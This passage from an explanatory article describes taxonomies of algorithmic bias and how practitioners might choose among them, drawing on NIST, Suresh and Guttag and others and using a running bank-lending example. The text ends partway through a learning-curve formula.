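# Taxonomies of algorithmic bias and their use by practitioners

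## What a bias taxonomy is and why researchers were asked to write them

Algorithmic bias is systematic and unfair disadvantage to some people or groups that arises from a computer system or from how people use it. It can come from old records that reflect past discrimination, a sample that leaves people out, a badly chosen measure of success, or staff who trust a score too much. A bias taxonomy names the kinds of bias and groups them by a stated principle, such as the project stage at which each one enters. It is meant for practitioners, the people who build, buy, deploy or audit AI systems, rather than for researchers who study fairness.

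Scholars have classified bias in computer systems since the 1990s, but the call to do so for practitioners is more recent. In *A Framework for Fairness*, Richardson and Gilbert (2021) reviewed the tools that fairness researchers had produced and asked why industry seldom used them. Most were software toolkits, which measure differences between groups and sometimes adjust the model, or checklists of questions and tasks for a team to work through. The remedies they collected include a suggestion that fairness experts write taxonomies of existing biases, so that practitioners can recognise and counter them.

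Richardson and Gilbert credit the idea to an earlier work, most likely *Assessing and addressing algorithmic bias in practice* (2018), by Cramer, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues. The evidence is indirect and comes from a later survey, *Debiasing Methods for Fairer Neural Models in Vision and Language Research* (2022), which closely follows their review on what practitioners need. The survey cites two works on the need for taxonomies, the article by Cramer and colleagues and a 2020 study of fairness checklists by Madaio and colleagues. It also cites Cramer and colleagues on a related request for short summaries that explain biases and where they come from.

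Three of the four researchers who wrote that article had already set out their reasoning in a paper written largely at the music company Spotify. *Assessing and Addressing Algorithmic Bias* (Springer, Garcia-Gathright and Cramer, 2017) drew on conversations with product teams that worked with machine learning. It described three existing classifications of bias, but busy teams needed a version they could apply. The researchers tried to provide one by condensing those classifications into a checklist.

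### The problem the recommendation answers

Springer and colleagues found the literature scattered across research communities that had little in common. Even a motivated practitioner had trouble keeping up. A method that worked in a published study might not work in a commercial product, and there were no standard procedures for assessing bias.

Richardson and Gilbert report that practitioners who tried a toolkit or a checklist often felt overwhelmed. Some thought they were unqualified, some found ethics too hard to turn into a procedure, and some came away with more questions than before. In several interview studies, practitioners asked for taxonomies of harms and biases, explanations that were easy to digest, guidelines for each stage of a project, and worked examples from their own line of business. In *Towards Fairness in Practice*, Richardson and colleagues (2021) had 20 practitioners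 use toolkits in a simulated scenario. The toolkits strongly influenced the practitioners' decisions, but the presentation of the results needed much improvement.

Suppose a bank trains a model on ten years of borrower records to predict whether new applicants will repay, and loan officers use the predictions to approve or refuse loans. To check whether the system treats women and men fairly, an engineer at the bank looks for a fairness metric, a formula that compares a model's results between groups. The engineer has to choose among many, since the surveys that Richardson and Gilbert discuss include 10, 19 and 20 of them.

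One of those surveys sorts the metrics into three families. Independence requires the model to approve the same share of applicants in each group. Separation requires it to approve the same share of those who would in fact repay, and likewise of those who would not. Sufficiency requires that applicants with the same prediction repay equally often, whichever group they belong to. With *A* for the group, *R* for the model's prediction and *Y* for actual repayment, the conditions are:

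- independence: *R* ⊥ *A*
- separation: *R* ⊥ *A* | *Y*
- sufficiency: *Y* ⊥ *A* | *R*

The sign ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and the bar means "given". If 90% of the men and 80% of the women who apply can repay, a model that got every case right would approve the same percentages. It would satisfy separation and sufficiency but fail independence. The engineer therefore has to choose among these criteria, and the formulas provide no basis for the choice. Richardson and Gilbert note that this choice usually falls to people who do not know the research, and that society has not settled the question.

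A taxonomy helps practitioners consider what could have gone wrong before they choose a metric. Richardson and Gilbert also report a rival proposal for reducing the load, in which toolkits would filter their results and show only the alarming ones. They object that developers' preferences would then determine what users see, and that what matters varies by context. Somebody also has to decide which biases to include in a taxonomy, but readers can inspect the list and dispute it, which is harder to do with results that software has hidden.

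### What "bias" means

Much of the confusion starts with the word "bias". Statisticians use it for a systematic error in an estimate or a sample. The bias of an estimate is its average value minus the true value, which has nothing to do with fairness. Suppose 10% of applicants in every group would default on a loan, but the bank's model predicts 13% for every group. The model has a statistical bias of three percentage points and the bank lends too cautiously, but the error affects men and women equally. If the model instead correctly predicts 10% for men but predicts 16% for women, its statistical bias disadvantages women, so it is also algorithmic bias.

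An accurate model can also produce an unfair result. Suppose one group defaults on loans more often because employers have long paid its members less. A model that predicts this exactly has no statistical bias, but a bank that uses it to decide who gets credit still perpetuates the group's disadvantage. Whether the bank should correct for that is a moral and legal question that accuracy tests can't settle.

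Springer and colleagues had the same difficulty defining bias in data. They began with an existing definition, "a systemic distortion in the data that compromises its representativeness", but realized that perfectly representative data would reproduce the inequalities of the society they came from. So they amended the definition to say that the data should be as representative as the application requires, and perhaps representative of the world that the team would like to see. The second half of the amendment turns a technical property into a decision about goals, which somebody at the bank has to make.

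The usual starting point for unfair bias is Friedman and Nissenbaum's 1996 definition, quoted in slides by Garcia-Gathright, Springer and Cramer (2018). It says that biased computer systems "systematically and unfairly discriminate against certain individuals" or groups in favour of others. Both conditions must hold, so a glitch that loses one application doesn't count, because it is unfair to that applicant but not systematic. Nor does refusing people who have no income, which is systematic but which few would call unfair. *Assessing and Addressing Algorithmic Bias*, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues' revised version of the Spotify paper, changes "systematic" to "systemic" because, in their view, the older word suggested intent, while most of the trouble comes from oversight.

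The oldest recorded case, according to Richardson and Gilbert, shows what happens when people confuse the two meanings. In the 1980s St George's Hospital Medical School in London used a program for the first screening of its applicants. Its makers had designed it to imitate the admissions staff, and its results agreed with theirs in 90 to 95% of cases. After a few years staff noticed worrying patterns in who was admitted, but the school's review board treated the program's close agreement with human scores as evidence that it wasn't biased. The Commission for Racial Equality, the British watchdog at the time, then examined the program and found that it gave weight to names and places of birth and penalised applicants whose names sounded "non-Caucasian", because it had accurately reproduced the staff's own bias.

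The opposite mistake is to treat every difference between groups as unfair. Springer and colleagues say a major struggle in bias research is telling whether a measured gap comes from the system or from ordinary variation between populations. If women at the bank receive smaller loans than men, the gap is worth investigating, but the women may have asked for smaller loans.

In machine learning, "bias" can also refer to inductive bias, the assumptions that any learning method needs to go from past examples to new cases. One such assumption is that applicants with similar finances will repay at similar rates.

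### Harms, sources and the life cycle

A bias matters because of the harm it leads to. Richardson and Gilbert distinguish two kinds of harm, following a 2017 talk by the researcher Kate Crawford. Allocative harm occurs when a group loses out on resources or opportunities, as when the bank refuses loans to members of the group or charges them more. Representational harm occurs when a system stereotypes a group, demeans it or makes it invisible. The bank would cause representational harm if its automated letters assumed that every business owner was a man, even if women got loans on equal terms.

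The source of a bias is the point at which it enters a project, and finding it means following the project through its life cycle. At the bank, the first stage is framing the problem. Someone decides that a good customer is one who never pays late, although a borrower who pays late but in full may cost the bank little. The next stage is the data, which covers how past borrowers repaid but includes no repayment history for people the bank turned away. In training, engineers choose a type of model and the quantity it should optimise. In evaluation, they test the model, perhaps only on the average applicant. Officers then begin to use it, and they may follow it too readily, overrule it selectively, or apply it to mortgages when it was trained on car loans.

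Separating source from harm is useful because one harm can have several sources. Suppose the bank refuses too many creditworthy women. The old records may contain too few women for the model to learn from, or the predictions may be sound but the officers may overrule favourable ones more often when the applicant is a woman. Neither the refused applicant nor someone who looks only at the final approval rates can tell which happened.

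Garcia-Gathright and colleagues give teams three places to start looking: the input data, the decisions that the algorithm and the team make, and the outcomes for particular groups. The earlier version of their paper notes that a team can examine data and design decisions before a project begins, but needs at least a working model and some knowledge of the field to examine outcomes. On the first day, the bank could ask who is missing from its records, but it would need predictions before it could compare how often creditworthy women and men are refused.

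### Taxonomies and catalogues

A list of bias types without a stated principle of order is better called a catalogue. Richardson and Gilbert contrast one survey, which lists 23 types "not organized in any format", with others that arrange types in hierarchies; their own review arranges them as a tree. The difference is partly in the work required. The bank would have to check its whole system for each of the 23 types in a catalogue, whereas a taxonomy by life-cycle stage lets the people who gathered the records take the entries on data and the loan officers' managers take those on use.

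Organizing biases by a principle also exposes gaps. If a taxonomy has nine entries under data and none under use, a reader can see that whoever wrote it either thought officers caused no harm or forgot about them. The same omission would be hard to spot in an alphabetical list. But a catalogue is easy to extend, since a newly described bias needs only a name and a line of explanation, while a taxonomy may have no good place for it.

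### What people expect a taxonomy to do

Richardson and Gilbert recommended that researchers write bias taxonomies, hoping that practitioners would recognise biases and counter them. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019), which classifies biases by life-cycle stage, adds the intermediate aim of a vocabulary that everyone involved can share. Each of these three aims needs its own kind of evidence. Richardson and Gilbert's recommendation rests on what practitioners and researchers said would help, which is weaker evidence than a comparison between people who had a taxonomy and people who did not.

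The first expectation is that a taxonomy helps people notice biases they would have missed. Suresh and Guttag hope that practitioners will use their framework to anticipate problems before they collect data or deploy a model. At the bank, an entry on people missing from the data might prompt an engineer to ask about the refused applicants, who were overlooked because they do not appear in the repayment records. Researchers could test this expectation by counting the real problems that teams find with and without the list. However, Springer and colleagues write that candidate biases are often easy to find, and that a search turns up so many that a team cannot tell which to tackle first. A taxonomy that makes people notice more could then add to the overload it was supposed to relieve, unless something else helps them set priorities.

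The second purpose of a taxonomy is to give problems agreed names. Suresh and Guttag want terms that are neither too broad nor already in use for something else, and many existing terms fail on one count or the other. Richardson and Gilbert report that "representation bias" is also called "data bias", and that one author uses "algorithmic bias" only for what the algorithm adds to the data, which is much narrower than the common meaning. If the bank's statistician reports that the model is unbiased, the compliance officer may take this to mean that it does not discriminate, and neither may notice the misunderstanding. Practitioners have also asked for help in explaining fairness problems to managers, and an agreed term with a one-line definition would be a start. A taxonomy serves this purpose if two people who examine the same system independently give the same problem the same name.

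The third expectation, that the name of a bias will point to its remedy, is the most demanding. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) describes the habit that a taxonomy would have to replace, in which mitigation often means just enforcing a somewhat arbitrary fairness metric on an existing system by any available means. For example, the bank might lower the score that women need until approval rates match. If the records contain too few women, the predictions for women will remain as unreliable as before, and some women will get loans they cannot repay. If officers are overruling good predictions, they can keep doing so under the new threshold. More records of women would help in the first case, and new rules or training for the officers would help in the second.

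Springer and colleagues argue that Friedman and Nissenbaum's three categories (bias that exists before the system, bias from technical constraints, and bias that emerges in use) do not lead to underlying causes and so are hard to use for finding solutions. They prefer a scheme by Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist who studies the web, with six types: activity, data, sampling, algorithm, interface and self-selection bias. These form a cycle in which each step passes biased data to the next. The cycle has no obvious beginning, but a team can pick one step and intervene there. Springer and colleagues had worked with product teams, but they do not report trying the two schemes side by side. They also warn that there is no method yet for correcting many biases, and that a fix usually takes detailed knowledge of the particular product.

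Completing one of these tasks does not guarantee success at the next. The bank's staff may notice that they know nothing about how refused applicants would have repaid, and may all agree on a name for the problem. To find out directly, the bank would still have to lend to some applicants its model would reject, and accept the losses.

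## Choosing a principle for sorting biases

A bank that trains a lending model has no repayment records for the applicants it refused. Depending on its sorting principle, a taxonomy might class this gap as a prejudice inherited from earlier loan officers, as an unrepresentative sample, or as a loop in which each year's refusals remove people from the next year's data. A taxonomy by life-cycle stage would put it under data. All of these descriptions can be true at once, but each gives the bank something different to examine: its old lending policy, its statistics, its model updates, or the work of whoever gathered the records.

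### Where the bias originates

Friedman and Nissenbaum's 1996 taxonomy sorts biases by origin. Pre-existing bias comes from social institutions, practices and attitudes, and exists before anyone builds the system. Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology, or from how engineers turn human matters into a form a computer can process. Emergent bias appears only when people use the system, typically some time after the designers have finished.

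Their examples predate modern machine learning but are easy to apply to it. An automated loan adviser has a pre-existing bias if its designers made it mark down applicants from "undesirable" neighbourhoods. An airline booking system had a technical bias because its screen could show only a few flights at a time, so travel agents seldom saw the flights it ranked low. A cash machine with long written instructions acquires an emergent bias when a bank installs it in a neighbourhood where many people cannot read.

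Knowing the origin of a bias helps establish who has to act. Engineers can often remove a technical bias without a policy change. They can't resolve a pre-existing bias alone, because someone has to decide what the system should do instead of copying past practice. The first to act on an emergent bias should be whoever runs the system now, who may be a customer of the firm that built it.

Sorting biases by origin hides how they reach the model. If the bank's officers used to refuse women out of prejudice, the resulting bias is pre-existing, but it could reach the model through missing records, past decisions that the model learns to imitate, or a variable such as career breaks. Springer and colleagues raised this kind of difficulty when they objected that the 1996 categories do not point to underlying causes. They gave no worked example, so the objection still needs to be tested.

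Suppose the bank's model treated women and men alike when it was introduced, but two years later it rejects too many creditworthy women. A reviewer calls the bias "emergent". The team now knows that it should compare the present with the launch before it searches the original code for a mistake. That is useful, but at least four findings would fit the word:

- More women now run their own businesses, and the model learned from the records of salaried employees. The bank needs newer records and a retrained model.
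- The bank has started to use a model built for car loans to decide on mortgages. It should stop, or test the model on mortgages first.
- Newly hired officers misread a middling score as a recommendation to refuse. They need training or a clearer display.
- Researchers have found that career breaks say little about whether people repay, but the model still counts them against applicants. The engineers have to revise its inputs.

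The objection holds for the top-level categories, because labeling a bias "emergent" narrows the search for a remedy but does not identify one. It applies less to the whole taxonomy, because Friedman and Nissenbaum divide emergent bias further, into new knowledge that a system fails to reflect and mismatches between its design and its users. The last two findings fit those subdivisions well, but the first two fit only loosely.

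Later use of the term has not made it more precise. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines "emergent bias" as use of a system outside its planned domain. This definition covers the mortgages but not the untrained officers. The guide's glossary gives the same definition for "concept drift", which other researchers use for data that gradually stop matching the present. A reviewer who reports an emergent bias should therefore also state what has changed since the launch.

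### How one bias feeds the next

Springer and colleagues preferred a scheme that follows bias around a cycle. Baeza-Yates (2016) presented an early version in a keynote, and the six types that they list come from it. The fuller account by Baeza-Yates (2018), in *Bias on the Web*, has seven labels, with "interaction bias" where the earlier list had "interface bias", and one addition, second-order bias:

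- **Activity bias:** a few people produce most of the content. In a 2009 sample of almost 40,000 active Facebook users, 7% wrote half the posts.
- **Data bias:** the content is skewed or of uneven quality. By one estimate, more than half of the most popular websites are in English, the native language of about 5% of the world's people.
- **Sampling bias:** the part of the data that an analyst uses differs from the whole, or is too small.
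- **Algorithmic bias (in the narrow sense):** the algorithm adds a distortion that the input data did not contain.
- **Interaction bias:** page layout and users' habits affect what people click. Nobody can click on an item that the page does not show.
- **Self-selection bias:** people choose what to read and whether to contribute, and they tend to pick answers that match their beliefs.
- **Second-order bias:** the results return to the web as new content and new data, and the cycle starts again.

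A photo-sharing site that suggests tags shows how the loop works. The site learns what to suggest from tags that users have typed. Once it offers suggestions, users pick from them and type fewer tags of their own, so the site gradually loses the fresh data it depends on. Baeza-Yates concludes that such a site should not suggest tags.

Sorting by place in the cycle is useful when a team wants to know why a bias persists and where to interrupt it. A video service has no viewing data for films it never recommends, so it keeps leaving them out. The usual remedy is to mix some randomly chosen films into the recommendations and see whether people watch them. The service loses some views this way, because those films take places that could have gone to proven favourites.

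The cycle is less useful for a bias that enters once and does not circulate, such as a badly chosen definition of a good customer. Its steps can also be hard to measure separately. Baeza-Yates notes that interaction biases depend on one another, so web developers always see their combined effect.

The types of bias in Baeza-Yates's cycle also do not identify causes more precisely than the 1996 categories. In a set of Amazon reviews from 2013, 4% of active users had written half the reviews. Baeza-Yates doubted that so few volunteers would write so much, and soon afterwards Amazon began a campaign against paid fake reviews, in which it sued almost 1,000 people. Enthusiasts and paid writers can produce the same lopsided figures, and "activity bias" fits both, but a company would respond to them very differently. The cycle does add the order of events, so a team that finds a skew at one step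 knows which earlier step to inspect and which step the skew will affect next.

### What kind of cause is at work

The NIST guide uses three categories. Systemic bias results from institutional procedures and practices that favour some groups over others, with or without conscious prejudice. Statistical and computational bias comes from systematic errors in samples, data processing or models. Human bias is systematic error in how people think, alone or in groups, for example when a reviewer notices only evidence that supports a first impression.

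Schwartz and colleagues chose this division because they thought organisations focused on data and algorithms and overlooked the other two kinds of cause. The division is therefore useful for deciding which experts a review needs. A statistician can test whether a sample represents the population, but may not know how a lending policy developed or how loan officers read a score.

Their discussion of disability shows why that matters. An employer can compare how disabled and non-disabled applicants score on an automated test and find no difference on average. The test may still exclude a capable applicant who cannot operate it, and two people with the same disability may need different adjustments. Excluding that applicant can be illegal discrimination under US law even if the group averages are equal. A review confined to statistical bias would probably miss this. A reviewer looking for systemic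 bias would have reason to ask whether the employer designed the process for people with disabilities, since the guide counts inaccessible design as systemic.

The guide arranges 51 named biases in a tree under the three categories. The statistical and human branches have 24 entries each, and the systemic branch has three: historical, societal and institutional bias. So a team that worked through the tree entry by entry would spend little time on one of the areas that Schwartz and colleagues consider neglected. Some entries also duplicate each other. For example, "inherited bias" and "error propagation" are both defined as one model's faulty output becoming another model's input.

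Sorting biases by cause is harder still because several kinds of cause often contribute to the same bias. The guide gives software that infers gender from photographs of faces as an example of systemic bias. The software often mistakes boys for girls and older women for men, and its accuracy varies between ethnic groups. But the guide attributes part of the problem to training data that represent some groups poorly, which is a statistical cause by the guide's own definition. Similarly, years of unfair refusals would be a systemic cause of the bank's missing records, and the sample they left is statistically unrepresentative. If the bank classifies the problem as only statistical, it may correct the sample but keep the policy that distorted it.

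Baeza-Yates classifies types of bias as statistical, cultural or cognitive, and allows a type to belong to more than one category. A table in his article marks data bias as all three. It marks algorithmic bias as statistical and puts question marks under cultural and cognitive, because programs probably encode some of their creators' biases of both kinds.

Baeza-Yates also differs from Schwartz and the rest of the NIST team on what naming such biases can achieve. He says any remedy starts with awareness, although he accepts that awareness alone is not enough. The NIST team warns that human biases are mostly unconscious and that knowing about them does not bring them under control. If the team is right, a bank that tells its officers about confirmation bias should still check whether the officers' decisions change.

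### What people mean by "bias", and whether it matters

Some taxonomies sort the meanings of the word "bias". *Bias in Machine Learning* (Hellström, Dignum and Bensch, 2020) surveys how researchers use the word and groups its meanings into three categories: a biased world, data generation and learning. It keeps "model bias" as a separate term for what an evaluator observes in the finished model, so readers can tell whether a report describes a possible cause or a measured result.

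For the biased world, one of their examples is the link between cooking and women in a set of labelled images. They call this co-occurrence bias and give a way to measure it. If *c*(*o*, *g*) is the number of times that an item *o* appears together with a group *g*, and *G* is the set of groups, the score is:

*b*(*o*, *g*) = *c*(*o*, *g*) / Σ *c*(*o*, *g*′), where the sum runs over every group *g*′ in *G*

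If 100 images show someone cooking, 70 of them a woman and 30 a man, the score for women is 0.7. With two groups, any score above 0.5 counts as a positive association. That threshold makes sense only if the groups appear about equally often overall. If 70% of all the images showed women, a score of 0.7 would not indicate a special link between women and cooking.

In data generation, biases can come from the choice of inputs and outputs, from measurement, from sampling, from the people who label examples, or from an earlier model's output. Uncertainty bias is an example from learning. A bank may approve a loan only if a model predicts repayment with, say, at least 80% confidence. The model's confidence tends to be lower for groups with few past borrowers, so the bank may refuse their members even when the model predicts that they will repay.

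The learning category also contains inductive bias, which every method needs. Training is a search through a set of candidate functions, Ω, for the one with the smallest error *L* on past cases:

*f*\* = arg min *L*(*f*), for *f* in Ω

The smaller Ω is, the stronger the inductive bias. If Ω is too large, the chosen function may fit accidents in the data, and if it is too small, the function may miss real patterns. Now suppose the bank requires the model to be wrong equally often for women and men:

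*P*(*f*(*x*) ≠ *y* | *A* = 0) = *P*(*f*(*x*) ≠ *y* | *A* = 1)

Here *x* is an applicant's data, *y* is the correct answer, and *A* is the applicant's group. Every function that breaks the rule drops out of Ω. The engineers have increased the inductive bias to reduce the model bias, which Hellström and colleagues call fighting bad bias with good.

They warn that the formula for such conditions takes *y* to be correct. If *y* records what earlier officers decided, a model can satisfy the condition perfectly and still be exactly as prejudiced as they were. Whether that is a fault depends on the model's purpose. An applicant who wants to know whether the bank will accept an application needs a model that predicts the bank's decisions, prejudices included. But the bank should not want such a model to advise its officers.

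Clear definitions do not establish whether a particular bias needs correcting. To address that question, *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (Danks and London, 2017) defines bias as deviation from a standard, which may be statistical, moral, legal or of some other kind. The same facts can therefore be biased by one standard and not by another. The paper cites figures in which women made up 7.8% of US aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both professions deviate from the general population, but judging whether either figure reflects an injustice requires a moral standard and further facts.

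Danks and London combine the standard with five sources of bias. The training data may differ from the system's intended setting. The algorithm may have what they call focus bias, meaning that it uses information it should not or ignores information that matters. The processing method may be skewed. People may also use the system outside its intended setting or misinterpret its output.

Their example of a self-driving car shows that the type of bias depends on the intended use. Suppose a company trains a car only on American roads. If the company meant it for the United States and somebody runs it in Britain, the bias comes from the change of setting. If the company meant it for the whole world, the bias comes from the training data. The car makes the same mistakes in both cases, so a team has to write down the intended use before it can classify the bias.

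Danks and London separate problematic biases from neutral or helpful ones. For example, developers of a system that allocates healthcare might deliberately train it on data that reflect a fairer distribution of care than the present one. The system would be statistically biased but closer to the moral standard. Developers may also choose a statistically biased method because it gives steadier results on small samples. If they know how a sample is skewed, they can sometimes offset the error with an opposite bias in the processing.

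This approach helps a team decide whether to respond to a measured deviation, but it gives no formula for the decision, and people can disagree about the standard. A car that gives priority to its passengers is biased if all lives count equally, but not if a car may favour the people inside it. Danks and London add that favouring passengers might be justified overall if nothing else would persuade people to adopt a technology that saves many lives. A company could use the same reasoning to dismiss an inconvenient finding as a harmless deviation. A reviewer should therefore record which standard the team used, who chose it and who is worse off because of the deviation.

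The five sources also include no separate category for feedback loops. Silva and Kenney (2018), in *Algorithms Platforms and Bias*, modified and extended the model to locate ethnic bias in automated decisions. Their version sorts nine types of bias into five phases, the last of which is feedback.

### Sorting on several dimensions

Maghool and Ceravolo (2026), in *The Gold in Bias*, make a complaint about sorting by source that resembles the one Springer and colleagues made in 2018: it does not by itself guide the design of a remedy. They keep source as one dimension and add three more. Each bias gets a description on all four:

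- **source:** societal prejudices, human subjectivity or technical limitations
- **stage:** one or more of seven steps from data collection to the period after deployment
- **technical limitation:** biased data, missing data, systematic misclassification, wrong labels, inadequate features, imbalance between groups, or a misleading context or prompt
- **evidence:** internal validity, which concerns whether the model's behaviour follows from its intended design, or external validity, which concerns whether it holds up in other settings

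They apply the scheme to 30 types of bias. These are five of the codings:

| Bias | Source | Technical limitation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical | Societal prejudices | Biased data | External |
| Survivorship | Societal prejudices | Missing data | External |
| Subjectivity | Societal prejudices, human subjectivity | Biased data, missing data | Internal and external |
| Cultural | Societal prejudices, human subjectivity | Wrong labels | External |
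| Confirmation | Human subjectivity | Missing data, inadequate features, misleading context | Internal |

In a tree, each bias normally has one place, and the first division determines its neighbours. A tree that first divided biases by source would put historical and survivorship bias together, but the technical dimension separates them. In historical bias, the model has learned patterns in the data that a fair system should not follow, such as a past preference for hiring men. In survivorship bias, the data and the model both lack features of the real situation, as when an analyst looks for the causes of business success by studying only firms that still exist. Inspecting the hiring records more closely could reveal the preference for men, but the analyst would need other sources to find the failed firms.

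Separate dimensions also let people search in more than one way. An auditor can find every bias that involves missing data, whatever its source, and a manager can find every bias that arises at deployment. The four dimensions have 3, 7, 7 and 2 values, so 19 labels can describe 294 combinations, even if each bias gets only one value per dimension. A tree that made the same distinctions would need 294 end points. If it divided biases by source and then by stage, it would repeat the list of seven technical limitations 21 times.

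Sorting biases on four dimensions also requires more judgement. If two reviewers agree 90% of the time on each dimension, and their disagreements are unrelated, they will agree on all four only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Some of the published codings are already inconsistent or debatable. Maghool and Ceravolo attribute confirmation bias to societal prejudices in their general account but to human subjectivity in the worked example. They also attribute survivorship bias to societal prejudices, although an analyst can forget about failed firms without being prejudiced against anyone.

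An extra dimension is worth adding only if it separates cases that people would handle differently. The table lists the same two stages, data collection and feature preparation, for all five biases, so the stage doesn't help distinguish them. It could matter a great deal to the bank, because different departments are responsible for problems in the old records and problems in how officers use the predictions.

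### A procedure for choosing

A team can choose a principle before it looks at any particular list of biases.

1. **Write down the decision that the classification should inform.** "Understand our biases" is too vague. "Decide whether the supplier or the bank must correct this problem" is specific enough to rule out some principles.
2. **Name the people who will do the sorting, and what they can see and change.** A buyer who has no access to the training data cannot reliably tell a sampling error from a labelling error, but can observe how the staff use the system.
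3. **Note the stage of the project.** Before launch there is no record of how users respond, so a feedback cycle can only be a forecast. After launch, the team can check it against data.
4. **Match the principle to the decision.** The table below gives starting points.

| Decision | Likely users | When | Principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to act on a problem | Managers, buyers, auditors | After someone finds it | Origin |
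| Where to interrupt a bias that keeps returning | Product teams | In operation | Feedback cycle |
| Which experts a review needs | The person planning it | Before the review | Kind of cause |
| Whether a measured difference needs a response | Engineers, lawyers and representatives of those affected | Evaluation, or after a complaint | Standard from which it deviates |
| Which part of the work to check | The team building the system | During development | Life-cycle stage |
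| How to compare findings from many systems | A central audit office | Throughout | Several dimensions |

5. **Try the principle on a few problems that the organisation already knows about.** Two people should sort them separately. If they often disagree, the definitions need work. If nearly everything lands in one category, or if every category would lead to the same action, the principle does not suit the decision.
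6. **Add a second dimension only where one category contains problems that need different actions.** The bank might start with origin and find that its "emergent" group includes both outdated records and untrained officers. Adding the life-cycle stage would separate them, and the bank could leave the other categories as they are.

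## Recognising seven sources of bias in a machine learning project

A team sorting biases by life-cycle stage can use the seven sources named in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, in its final version (2021). Historical bias exists in the world before anyone collects data. Representation and measurement bias enter during data collection, aggregation and learning bias during model building, evaluation bias during testing, and deployment bias when people use the model. The earlier version, Suresh and Guttag's *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), listed six sources. Learning bias is probably the addition, because its definition relies on an article from 2021.

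The framework defines each type of bias and indicates which projects are prone to it, but gives few tests for confirming a suspected bias. A team has to take such tests from other research or work them out from the definitions.

### Measuring the difference first

Most of the seven types come to light as a difference between groups, such as a diagnostic model that misses more disease in women than in men. A common measure is the gap in false negative rates (FNR), the shares of true cases that the model misses:

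gap = FNR(women) − FNR(men)

A gap between groups can be due to chance when one group is small. Suppose a model misses 400 of 2,000 sick men (20%) and 6 of 20 sick women (30%). The gap is 10 percentage points, but with so few women its 95% confidence interval runs from about −10 to +30, so the model may be just as good for women. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026), a study of chest X-ray models, fixed the decision thresholds on separate data and then recomputed each gap on 500 random resamples of the test patients. It resampled patients rather than images because images of the same person are not independent.

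A gap between groups that is too large to be chance may still reflect differences in who is in each group. In CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays, *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) reports an enlarged heart in 18.3% of Black patients, 11.5% of white patients and 12.9% of Asian patients, and in 15.4% of older patients and 10.3% of younger ones. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) describes earlier work in which some of the differences in error rates shrank when researchers resampled their test sets to account for race imbalance, age and disease prevalence. Another researcher reduced a gap in missed diagnoses between race groups by setting a separate threshold for each radiograph view, the angle from which the X-ray passes through the body.

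It makes sense to compare patients of similar age with the same kind of image before asking which type of bias is present. A gap between groups can do harm even if age or image type explains it. For example, if a hospital tended to X-ray one group from a less informative angle, those patients would get worse diagnoses.

### Historical bias

Historical bias, as Suresh and Guttag define it, can arise even when a team has measured and sampled its data perfectly, because the world those data reflect can lead to a harmful model. The team would typically see a model that scores well on the team's data but reproduces a familiar inequality or stereotype.

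Their example is word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words in such a way that related words get similar numbers. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, measured the gender bias of occupations by comparing two distances. In simplified form, the score for one occupation is:

bias(*w*) = ‖*w* − *m*‖ − ‖*w* − *f*‖

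Here *w* is the vector for the occupation, *m* is the average vector for words such as "man" and "he", and *f* is the average for the corresponding female words. A positive score means the occupation is closer to the female words. In embeddings trained on Google News, women's share of each occupation in the 2015 US workforce accounted for 46% of the variation in the scores. Occupations with about as many women as men had no measurable bias.

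Comparing the data with an outside count in this way is the best available check. If the data agree with a trustworthy count, the inequality is in the world. If they disagree, the team should look for a skewed sample or a faulty measure. But the result can be ambiguous. Garg and colleagues also had people's ratings of how stereotypically male or female each job was. When they analysed the ratings and workforce shares together, only the ratings still predicted the scores, so the embeddings matched stereotypes more closely than employment. The text is therefore a distorted record of who does the jobs, but it may be an accurate record of how journalists write about them, in which case the stereotype is part of the world that the model learned from.

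More recently, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, examined nearly 1.4 million online images and videos and found that women appeared younger than men across occupations and social roles, although the US census shows no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce. When the researchers had ChatGPT write CVs, applicants with women's names were on average 1.6 years younger than those with men's names and had almost a year less experience. An employer who found this pattern in recruitment software could not attribute it to a real age gap in the workforce. Among celebrities the gap was real, as the women pictured on the film site IMDb were on average 6.5 years younger than the men.

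Historical bias is easy to confuse with measurement bias because past discrimination can produce both. If employers paid women less for the same work, a bank's income records are correct and the bias is historical. If managers gave women lower ratings for the same work, the ratings are a faulty measure of performance, which is measurement bias.

### Representation bias

Representation bias occurs when the development sample, the data from which a team builds its model, contains too little of some part of the population, and the model then works less well for those people. Suresh and Guttag describe three ways this can happen:

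- **The team defines the wrong target population.** Data from Boston may not suit a model for Indianapolis, and thirty-year-old data from Boston may not suit Boston today.
- **The target population is right but includes a small minority.** If 5% of the adults in a medical dataset are pregnant, even a perfect sample gives the model little to learn from about pregnancy.
- **The sampling is uneven.** Hospitals may have data on an infectious disease only for patients who seemed ill enough to need further screening. A bank that has no repayment records for refused applicants has the same problem.

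The best-known case is ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled images that researchers have widely used to train and test image recognition. Its target population is in effect all natural images, but about 45% of the images in the collection came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Models trained on ImageNet did markedly worse on certain subjects, such as bridegrooms, when the pictures came from under-sampled countries like India or Pakistan.

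*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019) found a similar weakness in commercial services, whose accuracy on household items was around 15 to 20 percentage points lower for Somalia or Burkina Faso than for the United States. This gap suggests representation bias but doesn't prove it, because the labels or the model could also be the cause, and customers can seldom inspect the training data.

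A team that does have the data can begin by comparing the make-up of its sample with that of the people who will use the model. A shortage does not prove that the shortage caused the errors, however. For that, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, propose a learning curve for each group. The team trains the model on larger and larger portions of the data and plots the group's error, which usually follows a curve of this form:

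error(*n*) = α*n*^(−β) + δ

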